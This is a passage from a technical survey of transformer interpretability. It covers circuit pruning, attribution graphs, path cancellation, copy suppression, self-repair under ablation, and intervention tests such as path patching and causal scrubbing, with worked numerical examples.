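Retraining with different random seeds produced exceptions in both directions. On one copying task, all ten models worked on longer inputs, but only seven were converted into programs. On a task with three interleaved strings, none of the ten models worked reliably on longer inputs, but two were converted into programs.

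The method also has to match a model's mistakes on long inputs, and these may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore selected six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and pruned them using only short inputs. Three of them then met the 90% standard, so their original failure to meet it reflects their behaviour on long inputs more than how they solve the task on short ones.

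A matching program also differs from the original model in more than its missing parts. Its constants, normalization scales and split MLPs are all trained to reproduce the model's output, and this training could hide some of the damage from pruning. Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, but they think one could contain such programs for particular tasks.

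### Pruning by influence

For large language models, Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs instead. The nodes are prompt tokens, features, possible next tokens, and errors, which represent what the features fail to reproduce. With the attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, the direct effect of one node on another is linear for that prompt, so a single number describes each edge.

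To find the nodes that matter, they take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total over all edges into the same node. The results form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. (This $A$ is not an attention pattern.) The matrix $A^2$ then adds up all two-edge routes between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ all three-edge routes, and so on. The influence over routes of every length is

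$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the powers of $A$ eventually become zero and the series ends. The formula on the right gives the sum over all paths without listing any of them.

Suppose a logit has two inputs, feature $f$ with an edge weight of 6 and feature $g$ with −2. Feature $f$ gets 3 from one token and 1 from another, while $g$ gets all its input from the first token. The shares into the logit are 0.75 for $f$ and 0.25 for $g$, and the shares into $f$ are 0.75 and 0.25. The first token's influence on the logit is therefore

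$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.8125 ,$$

and the second token's is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The two add up to 1.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep enough edges to cover 98% of the total score. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to group similar features to make a graph readable.

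Taking absolute values prevents opposing routes from cancelling in the score, so a node can rank highly even if its total effect is close to zero. Influence is a share of the graph's edge weights, not a measured effect on the model. Ameisen and colleagues also calculate a completeness score, using "completeness" in a different sense from the one above. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from tokens and features rather than errors. If that share is low, even a well-pruned graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

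### Circuits for in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies it in a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences with ten possible states. Each training sequence comes from one of $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

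The model can use four strategies. It can count how often each state has appeared so far, or count which states have followed the current one. It can also use either single states or pairs of neighbouring states to identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence, and then recall that chain's probabilities.

To find the circuit for each strategy, the paper unrolls the model into a graph of its attention blocks, MLPs, input and output. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its average over a batch of inputs and measures the change in the prediction. This gives four sparse circuits. With minor changes, they retain much of the full model's performance on their own.

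When the model counts which states followed the current one, its circuit contains an induction head. When it instead recalls a chain from pairs of states, the first attention block copies the previous state, the first MLP encodes the pair, the second attention block averages the encoded pairs over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines this average with the current state. In a test, moving the averaged vector from one sequence to another made the model predict the next state according to the chain that generated the first sequence.

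The same architecture can contain different circuits, depending on the data and the stage of training. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorized them. With more chains, it learned the general method first, but if there were no more than an estimated 7,000, it would switch to memorizing them if training continued long enough.

The paper also builds a simplified attention-only model whose prediction is a weighted sum over four paths:

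$$w_A\, x_N + w_B \sum_i A^{(1)}_{Ni}\, x_i + w_C \sum_i A^{(2)}_{Ni}\, x_i + w_D \sum_i \big(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\big)_{Ni}\, x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the one-hot vector of the state at position $i$, $N$ is the last position, and the four weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The four terms are the direct path, the two single-head paths and the virtual head from the two-layer expansion, without any large tables.

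Early in training, $w_A$ drops to zero because repeating the last state is a poor prediction. The other three weights are then equal. In the final solution, $w_C$ is 1 and only the path through the second head remains. But the induction head needs the first head to attend to the previous state, and the main early training signal for this came from the path through only the first head. Pruning the finished model would remove that path, even though it was important for learning.

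### Scoring pairs of paths

The methods so far remove a part if the output barely changes without it. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a score from how trained paths work together. The paper studies a simplified transformer with no skip connections or MLPs, whose attention patterns depend directly on the original input. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, this transformer has $H^L$ paths.

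They show that the average trained network predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\frac{1}{H^L} \sum_{\pi, \pi'} U_{\pi\pi'}\, C_{\pi\pi'}(x, x') ,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ run over all paths. $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares what path $\pi$ carries for the first input with what path $\pi'$ carries for the second. The weight $U_{\pi\pi'}$ measures how much the trained weights along the two paths overlap. It can be negative, and it depends on the task.

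A four-path network that Tiberi and colleagues built to classify noisy sequences shows why pairs matter. One path reached about 94% accuracy alone, while the other three did no better than guessing. When combined with the accurate path, two of these made the network worse, but the third made it more robust to noise. Scoring each path by its own accuracy would have discarded the path that improved robustness along with the two harmful ones.

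For pruning whole heads, each head's score is the sum of $|U_{\pi\pi'}|$ over all pairs in which both paths go through that head. One test used a network with two layers of four heads, trained in the usual way to match an image with one of two labelled examples. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads cut the number of parameters by 25% and barely affected accuracy, without retraining. On a different image dataset, accuracy improved slightly.

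The theory takes the query and key weights as given and explains only how the network combines the resulting paths. It would need to be extended to cover an ordinary transformer, where skip connections create paths of different lengths and each layer's attention depends on earlier layers.

### Different runs find different circuits

If a task depended on one small set of paths, repeated searches should find roughly that set. Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in GPT-2 by training gates to find one subgraph that solves the name-completion task, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. When they tested a subgraph, they set all edges outside it to zero.

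| | First subgraph | Second subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total, which is only about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 searches with the penalty, compared with 20 edges that appeared in every search without it.

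The smallest subgraph found is a single path from the input through the first MLP, then through the value side of one late attention head to the output. It scored 86.7% by itself. Cutting any one of its three edges in the full model breaks the path completely, but accuracy stayed above 99%. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Since one cut had already broken the path, the second must have lowered accuracy by breaking other paths that use the same edges.

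Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the edges' contributions to the prediction approximately add up, many different sets of edges will have nearly the same total, just as 3 and 1 have the same sum as 2 and 2. The number of possible sets grows rapidly with the size of the model. Small differences between their totals don't matter as long as the right answer still scores highest.

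They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task and that researchers shouldn't present it as *the* mechanism. They still regard the circuits as meaningful. They think the alternatives are already active in the normal model and are not just backups that take over after damage.

The evidence for that last claim is less direct. A subgraph that works after everything else is set to zero may not be what the full model uses. The test was also lenient, because a subgraph only had to give the correct name a higher probability than one other name. With a related method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by training for the right answer with circuits found by training to match the model's full output distribution. On the same task, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges when trained for the right answer and 34% when trained to match the full distribution.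 Much of the variety among circuits therefore depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar variation but drew a different conclusion from it. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using word groups that ranged from rare to common. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, pairs of circuits shared on average 38% of their combined edges when they came from the same frequency group and 37% when they came from different groups. Circuits for rare words were usually larger, which could suggest that the model handles those words differently.

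To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one group's circuits to the edges common to all groups. The added edges helped with words from other groups 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own group. The edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of the same mechanism, and that a difference in edges alone isn't evidence of a different computation. When they trained small models to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference.

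The two papers agree that a single search doesn't identify a unique circuit, but they disagree about whether the alternatives share a common core. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues forced their subgraphs to differ, while Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ordinary ACDC runs on a simpler task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping only the edges that appear in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

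Huang and colleagues' programs are more stable, partly because a program doesn't record which head performs an operation. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that met the 90% standard produced the same program. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different random seeds to find the most frequent character. Pruning these models produced seven different graphs, but all ten models gave the same three-line program.

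## Cancellation between paths

Pruning keeps a few paths and relies on the rest making little difference. This is risky when large terms cancel, as they do in the worked two-layer example. The signed sum of its four terms, their net contribution, is 0.5. The sum of their absolute values, their gross contribution, is 9.5. Leaving out a single term changes the answer completely:

| Term left out | Sum of the other three |
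|---|---|
| Direct path (2) | −1.5 |
| First head (3) | −2.5 |
| Second head (−1.5) | 2 |
| Virtual head (−3) | 3.5 |

The output can be small even when individual paths contribute large amounts. Removing the virtual head makes the output seven times too large, and removing the direct path or the first head gives it the wrong sign.

### How large the error can be

If $D$ is the set of dropped paths and $c_p$ the contribution of path $p$, the error is at most the gross contribution of the dropped paths:

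$$\Big|\sum_{p \in D} c_p\Big| \le \sum_{p \in D} |c_p| .$$

A bound on the dropped terms can be useful. For example, if two logits differ by 2 and the dropped terms can change that difference by at most 0.5, dropping them cannot change the order of the two tokens.

The bound is useless when the dropped terms mostly cancel. If we drop both the first head and the virtual head in the example, it allows an error of 6, but the actual error is zero. A million dropped terms of size 0.00001 give a bound of 10, though with random signs their sum would typically be around 0.01. (The path norm of a ReLU network ignores signs too, and can be far too large for the same reason.)

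*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much this matters in language models. Oskin split the predicted token's logit into contributions from single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, then counted how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 90% of the total. The count depends on which total one uses. The table compares the worked example with a 12-layer model that has 46,080 such components.

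| 90% of which total | Worked example (4 terms) | 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 1 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 2 | 11,974 |
| Gross contribution | 4 | 23,971 |

Oskin prefers the net count and objects that the gross count treats the opposing contributions as part of the answer. But the worked example shows a weakness of the net count. The first head passes the 90% mark alone because its contribution of 3 is six times the true total. Reaching the total doesn't explain it, since the other terms still have to cancel the excess. Oskin's own tests also suggest this weakness. A search found sets of components, typically eight, that still produced the predicted token when everything else at that position was set to zero. The eight components with the highest contributions did so for only 7% of predictions.

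In this model, the negative contributions typically add up to 20 times the net, so the positive ones add up to 21 times the net and the gross contribution is 41 times the net. The top 53 components add up to 90% of the net, but the remaining components have a gross contribution about 40 times the net. The bound therefore allows an error of 4,000%, while the actual error is 10%. Across all 18 models in the study, the median ratio of negative contributions to the net was seven.

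### Erasing what an earlier head wrote

In the worked example, the first head writes 3, and the second head reads this and writes −3. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found the same arrangement in a small language model with four layers, numbered from 0. To track how much of a head's output $b$ is still in the stream $a$, they calculated

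$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone.

For one head in layer 0, this ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output. When Janiak and colleagues excluded that output from the value inputs of the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The erasure therefore happens mainly through V-composition, and in a path expansion it appears as virtual heads that cancel a single-head path.

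The single-head path is misleading when viewed alone. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the path seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But it favoured "bottom" just as much when the head received unrelated text, so this apparent contribution did not depend on the prompt. Janiak and colleagues found the same for three other prompts, although they studied only one writing head in one model.

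They interpret the erasure as memory management, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed because many components share the residual stream. Removing a signal that later layers no longer need would free space for other signals.

Whole layers can also partly cancel each other in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if both vectors have the same length, the second layer reverses a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart showed no such pattern, and neither did GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

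The opposition is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion, which shows that it depends directly on that output. The next layer almost completely reversed some directions of the earlier output and strengthened others.

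### Suppressing a prediction

A head can also lower the logit of a predicted token without reading the vector that supports the prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies such a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", components before the head predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head then attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

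The head's OV and QK matrices both fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. In a simplified test of the QK matrix, a query that predicted a token matched that token's key best for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution remained, measured on ordinary web text.

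Copy suppression looks different from erasure in a path expansion. The earlier prediction enters the head through the query, while the head's values come from the position of the first "love". When attention patterns are frozen, the suppression therefore appears as a separate negative path from "love" through this head, and the sum doesn't show that this path depends on the positive paths it opposes.

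It is unclear why models learn such heads. Removing this head's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may limit the model's confidence. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

Suppression aimed at a particular token may also be fairly rare. Oskin compared pairs of texts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In each text, the losing token usually still had a positive net contribution. It lost because the winning token's net contribution was typically three to five logits larger, and the contributions against the losing token were no different from those against any other token. This suggests that most of the negative contributions in Oskin's models don't target a specific competing token. The finding is compatible with the evidence for copy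 suppression, which targets only tokens already in the text.

### Changes that don't affect the prediction

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Suppose one path adds (6, 5) to the logits of two tokens and another adds (−5, −5). The gross contribution to the first logit is |6| + |−5| = 11. The gross contribution to the difference between the logits is only 1, because the second path lowers both logits equally. The cancellation in the first logit therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

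Subtracting each path's average contribution across all logits from its contribution to each logit avoids this problem, as does measuring contributions to the difference between two logits. Otherwise, even the measured direction of an effect can be wrong. When Oskin removed components from models trained by others, the predicted token's logit and its lead over the strongest competitor changed in opposite directions up to 45% of the time. A common shift can still matter indirectly, as with the GPT-2 neurons described earlier that make the model less confident by increasing the normalization divisor.

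Other cancellations come only from how we split the model. GPT-2 adds a token embedding and a position embedding, and each can have its own paths. In the worked example, suppose the position embeddings are zero. We now add 100 to every token embedding and subtract 100 from every position embedding. The stream is the same for every text, so the model hasn't changed. But the paths have:

| Path | From the token | From the position |
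|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 102 | −100 |
| First head | 303 | −300 |
| Second head | −101.5 | 100 |
| Virtual head | −303 | 300 |

The net contribution is still 0.5, but the gross contribution has risen from 9.5 to 1,609.5, and we could make it as large as we like. The same can happen between two heads that always attend to the same tokens, if we add a matrix to one head's OV matrix and subtract it from the other's. A large gross contribution may therefore reflect the chosen split more than the model.

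### A neuron that is active but seems to do nothing

When a component has almost no net effect, its paths may be weak, or they may be strong and cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* uses integrated path contributions to distinguish these cases in a handwritten-digit network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each, the same network used in the earlier comparison of baselines.

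Liu, Faragalla and colleagues chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and usually important, but whose contribution was only weakly related to its activation. On pictures of a 3, this neuron was active but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3", because the large positive and negative totals over its 16,384 paths to that logit nearly cancelled. These totals were about as large as the neuron's totals for the "9" logit, where its net contribution was clearly positive, and the "8" logit, where it was clearly negative.

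The result doesn't seem to come from the choice of baseline, since the positive and negative totals were similar for all four baselines. In direct interventions, replacing the signals on all the positive paths at once, or on all the negative ones, changed the logit by about the amount predicted from the path contributions.

Liu, Faragalla and colleagues chose this neuron because it was silent in this way, so they also measured cancellation for all 128 neurons in the layer, every digit and every logit. They divided the gross contribution by the absolute value of the net contribution, which gives 1 if nothing cancels and 19 for the worked example. This ratio was typically about three times as high for full paths as for a neuron's direct connections to the next layer. The distribution of ratios was nearly the same in networks trained from three random seeds.

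Some increase is expected, because splitting a contribution can raise the gross contribution but never lower it. For example, splitting a contribution of 1 into 4 and −3 raises the gross contribution from 1 to 7. The size of the increase is more informative. The gross contribution measured over connections to the next layer was only about a third of that measured over paths. Some neurons had small net and gross contributions, so a small net contribution doesn't always come from cancellation.

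The same method showed cancellation between attention heads in ViT-B/16, the image transformer discussed earlier. Pairing each head in block 1 with each head in block 5 gives $12 \times 12 = 144$ combinations. In all four image classes tested, the positive and negative totals for paths through these combinations were similar in size, so the net contribution was small.

The balance also changed from image to image. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues summarized the 144 contributions by a few recurring patterns, though they don't claim to know what the patterns mean. In each pattern, some head pairs push towards the correct class and others push away from it. Across 50 images of the same class, the patterns varied in strength and often changed sign. The patterns describe differences from the class average, so a change of sign doesn't mean that every path reversed its effect. But an average over images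 could hide much of what these head pairs do on a single image.

### Self-repair

Cancellation also makes ablation harder to interpret. Removing the first head from the worked example leaves the output at 0.5, because the head's contribution of 3 disappears together with the −3 that the second head wrote in response. The second head has only stopped cancelling a signal that is no longer there, but it looks as if it has compensated for the loss.

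McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, compensate strongly for changes to an earlier attention layer. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more to the original prediction, and late MLPs that had been lowering the predicted token's logit lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

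This model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for why models learn backups.

A path expansion of the intact model represents these two responses differently. It already includes the negative contribution of an MLP that merely stops opposing a signal after the damage, but it may show almost nothing for a backup head that starts contributing only then. McDougall and colleagues saw both responses in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. After they removed the three main heads that copy the correct name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the recovery because there was less for them to suppress. Backup heads attended more to the name and began to copy it. In both cases, the later heads' attention changed, so an expansion using the intact model's attention patterns would not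 have predicted the recovery.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally consists of releasing opposition that was already there. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Instead of just removing this signal, the researchers changed it gradually from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the answer. A part that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then jump, but they found roughly straight lines:

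$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

In the worked example, the second head contributes exactly $-1.5 - 3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the first head's output that remains. Because the slope is negative, Ahmad and colleagues would call the second head a counterweight. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

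This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in this task is ordinary cancellation, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single yes-or-no task, chose directions that write words related to truth and falsehood, and found that three of the ten heads they tested on name completion didn't follow the law. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the recovery into two kinds of response by other components and an effect of the final normalization. When ten important heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, one kind of response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered, so no single mechanism explained all of the recovery. Recovery also occurred when the heads stayed active but had less precise weights.

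The sum of several components' contributions can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing them. When Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions.

### When the wrong components win

In the examples so far, the cancelling parts have mostly left a reasonable answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where they don't. The researchers tested whether seven language models could close every parenthesis in lines of code that had one to four open. Each possible answer, from one closing parenthesis to four, was a single token. All the models were always right with one or two open parentheses, but every GPT-2 model failed every time with four.

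The models often contained the information needed for the right answer. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head's direct contribution favoured the correct token almost every time, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. Most other heads and neurons were reliable only for some numbers of parentheses, and many raised the logits of both right and wrong answers. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many faulty components outweigh a few sound ones.

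To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, boosting ten heads raised accuracy with four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The method also raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%. Boosting 20 heads for the parentheses task had little effect on general coding ability in two models and improved it in a third.

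The results show that the models contain useful signals that they underweight. The results are weaker evidence that the other components are faulty, since a head that adds noise here may be useful elsewhere. The boosted signal also passes through later layers, so the improvement may not come only from the heads' direct contributions to the logits. Rai and colleagues note that their analysis assumes these contributions simply add up and may miss components that suppress noise. Their synthetic prompts may also have exaggerated the benefit.

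### When to group cancelling paths

A defender of path expansions could reply that cancellation is often how a network computes its answer. To detect an edge in a picture, for example, a network can subtract the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other. In a uniform area the two terms are large and their sum is zero, which is correct because there is no edge.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest something similar for language models. A layer might produce several possible meanings for a token, and the next layer might use the context to remove the wrong ones. For instance, at "202" in "1,808,202", the first layer could produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next could keep only "million". This would fit their finding that the correction is selective, but they didn't test the idea directly.

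If some terms reliably cancel, grouping them can give a much simpler account. In the worked example, let the embeddings be $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead of 1 and 2. With the same attention patterns, the four terms at position two are

$$x_2 + 3x_1 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - 3x_1 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}.$$

The first head and the virtual head cancel for every pair of embeddings, and the model computes half the difference between the two tokens. The cancellation doesn't depend on the second head's attention pattern, because the first head writes the same amount at both positions and any weighted average of those outputs equals that amount.

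The cancellation depends on the first head's attention pattern. If that head attended to the second token from position two, it would contribute 6 there, the virtual head would contribute −4.5, and the group would add 1.5 to the output. Before treating a group as zero, we have to check that it stays near zero across the inputs we want to explain, including inputs that change the attention patterns.

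Grouping is safest when the split was arbitrary, as with the token and position embeddings. It can also work when the terms change together without cancelling completely. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues applied their method to a model of cells in a mouse retina, in which 256 paths between groups of model neurons lead to each output cell. For one cell, four combinations of positive and negative paths accounted for 88% of the variation in the path contributions over a film clip. In the full list of paths, inhibition became strong just as excitation peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's response. The net contributions alone would not show this timing.

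A group of paths can also hide a signal that affects other components before a later one erases it. The head that Janiak and colleagues studied wrote a vector that stayed in the residual stream throughout layer 1, where other components could read it. The head's paths to the logits nearly cancel, but removing it could still change the output through any component that used the vector before it was erased. Copy suppression is also easy to miss. When the suppressing head almost cancels the prediction "love", the group looks unimportant, but weakening only that head could bring "love" back.

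## Testing a path account by intervention

A path expansion with frozen attention patterns sums to the model's output even if the weights are random, so a correct sum is no evidence that we understand the model. But a claim that a few of the paths explain a behaviour can be false. In the worked two-layer example, the direct path contributes 2 but the output is 0.5, so it would be wrong to claim that the direct path explains the output.

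Researchers test such a claim by ablating all the other paths and measuring faithfulness.

### Sending different inputs down different paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this idea into a general method. Kevin Wang and colleagues had used a simpler version in 2022 to measure how attention heads affect each other. Path patching works as follows:

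1. Choose a real input $x_r$ and a replacement input $x_c$.
2. Find a component whose output goes to several places. Copy it, along with everything before it, so that each recipient has its own copy. Repeat until every path starts from its own copy of the input.
3. Feed $x_r$ to the chosen paths and $x_c$ to all the others.
4. Compare the output with the model's normal output on $x_r$.

Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and skip connections:

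$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input appears four times, once for each path. Giving each appearance its own name separates the paths:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Here $x_0$ skips both layers, $x_1$ goes through only $f_0$, $x_2$ through only $f_1$, and $x_3$ through both. If all four are equal, the output is the same as before. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ wrote, we set $x_3$ to the replacement input and the other three to the real input.

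Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(z) = \text{ReLU}(z - 3)$, the real input is 3 and the replacement is 1. The normal output is $3 + 6 + 6 = 15$. Setting $x_3 = 1$ replaces only the input that reaches $f_1$ through $f_0$. Then $f_1$ receives $2 + 3 = 5$ instead of 9 and writes 2 instead of 6, so the output is 11 and the claim is wrong by 4. Also replacing the input that reaches $f_1$ directly would lower the output to 9, so $f_1$ depends on that input too.

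The method works even though $f_1$ is nonlinear, because it doesn't have to assign each path a share of the output. It also doesn't need frozen attention patterns, so a claim can include paths that enter a head through its queries or keys.

All the unimportant paths receive the same replacement input. This is faster, because a program can calculate each repeated part once and reuse it, and it also lets opposite effects cancel. In the worked two-layer example, the path through the first head contributes 3 and the path through the virtual head contributes −3. If the replacement text's first embedding is 5 instead of 1 and the attention patterns stay fixed, patching only the first path raises the output from 0.5 to 12.5, and patching only the second lowers it to −11.5. Patching both leaves the output at 0.5, correctly showing that the pair has no joint effect. With a different replacement text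 for each path, the two effects would no longer cancel.

### Scoring an account

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the error of an account by its average unexplained effect:

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

$G_H$ is the output when only the chosen paths carry the real input, and $\delta$ measures how much two outputs differ, for example by their absolute difference. The average runs over many pairs of inputs. Dividing by the effect of replacing the input on every path gives a relative score:

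$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big]} .$$

In the small example, the total effect is $15 - 3 = 12$ and the unexplained effect is 4, so the account explains 67% of the total. The score can be negative if the chosen paths leave a larger effect unexplained than choosing no paths would.

It matters that $\delta$ is never negative. Suppose we measure the loss on two texts:

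| | First text | Second text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the chosen paths carry the real text | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| No path carries the real text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The account is wrong by 0.8 on each text, compared with 1.0 for no paths, so it explains 20%. Comparing the averages would give 100%, because the errors have opposite signs and cancel.

Signed averages are sometimes useful. If half of the questions are about which of two animals is bigger and half are about which is smaller, a general preference for common words cancels out, so the average better reflects the model's knowledge of animals. But averaging can also cancel out errors that matter, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures such as the average KL divergence.

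A large denominator can also make an account look better than it is. Suppose a confident model has a loss of 0.01, which rises to 10 if no path carries the real text. An account that only narrows the answer to two equally likely tokens has a loss of 0.69 but still scores 93%.

Even a perfect score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If nine identical components determine an answer by majority vote, any five of them reproduce it, and the test doesn't show that the other four do the same work. Replacing signals can also trigger self-repair, which changes the components under test.

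### How much the textbook account of induction explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. One first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, and two second-layer heads show induction patterns. The researchers replaced signals only on paths through the two induction heads and measured the change in loss on 100,000 text excerpts. Replacing the signals on all of these paths changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which they used as the total effect.

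In the textbook account, the induction heads' values and queries come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come from the previous-token head. The first three columns give the score when the account restricts only one of these inputs, and the last when it restricts all three:

| Account | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook paths | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
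| With same-position paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With a window of three tokens | | | | 55.2% |
| With paths for repeated words | | | | 73.5% |

The first improvement came from first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. These heads write a transformed copy of the current token there, and the induction heads read this copy as well as the original embedding.

The second came from longer matches like those described earlier, which rely on another first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens.

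To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the reduced model did much better or worse than the full one. One of the two induction heads also seemed to raise the probability of names and other words just because they had appeared earlier in the text, regardless of what preceded them. Adding the paths for this behavior gave the final 73.5%.

The textbook account therefore describes the full behaviour of these two heads poorly, but it describes induction itself better. Using a different baseline, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the three-token account explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction is useful, but only 46% on less common words that had already appeared. Some of the missing effect thus comes from another behaviour of the same heads, but induction itself also relies on more paths than the minimal circuit includes.

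### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information flows but not what it means. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which also requires a claim about what each important part computes.

Suppose we claim that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Replacing its output on (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4) should then leave the model's answer unchanged, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If the component actually transmits the size of the number, the answer will change. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every such swap that the account allows. For parts that are unimportant under the account, it substitutes their values on random inputs. Path patching is the special case in which the account includes no claims about meaning. Geiger (2025) treats both methods as part of causal abstraction,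 a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

To test whether a part of the model is unimportant, Redwood Research prefers to replace its value with one from another input rather than with zero or an average. This is because "unimportant" is supposed to mean that the part carries no relevant information about the particular input, whereas setting the part to zero tests whether the model would work without it.

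A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the test to what appears to be the same two-layer model. The textbook account recovered 35% of the loss difference that the induction heads make. Tested separately, its account of the values recovered 90%, the keys 79% and the queries 51%. Adding the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the overall recovery to 62%, and a three-token window raised it to 76%.

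The remaining error came partly from first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally recovered 91%, but this explains little about what they do. A more specific account, in which the heads that attend to earlier copies affect the queries as if they attended only to the current token, still recovered 86%.

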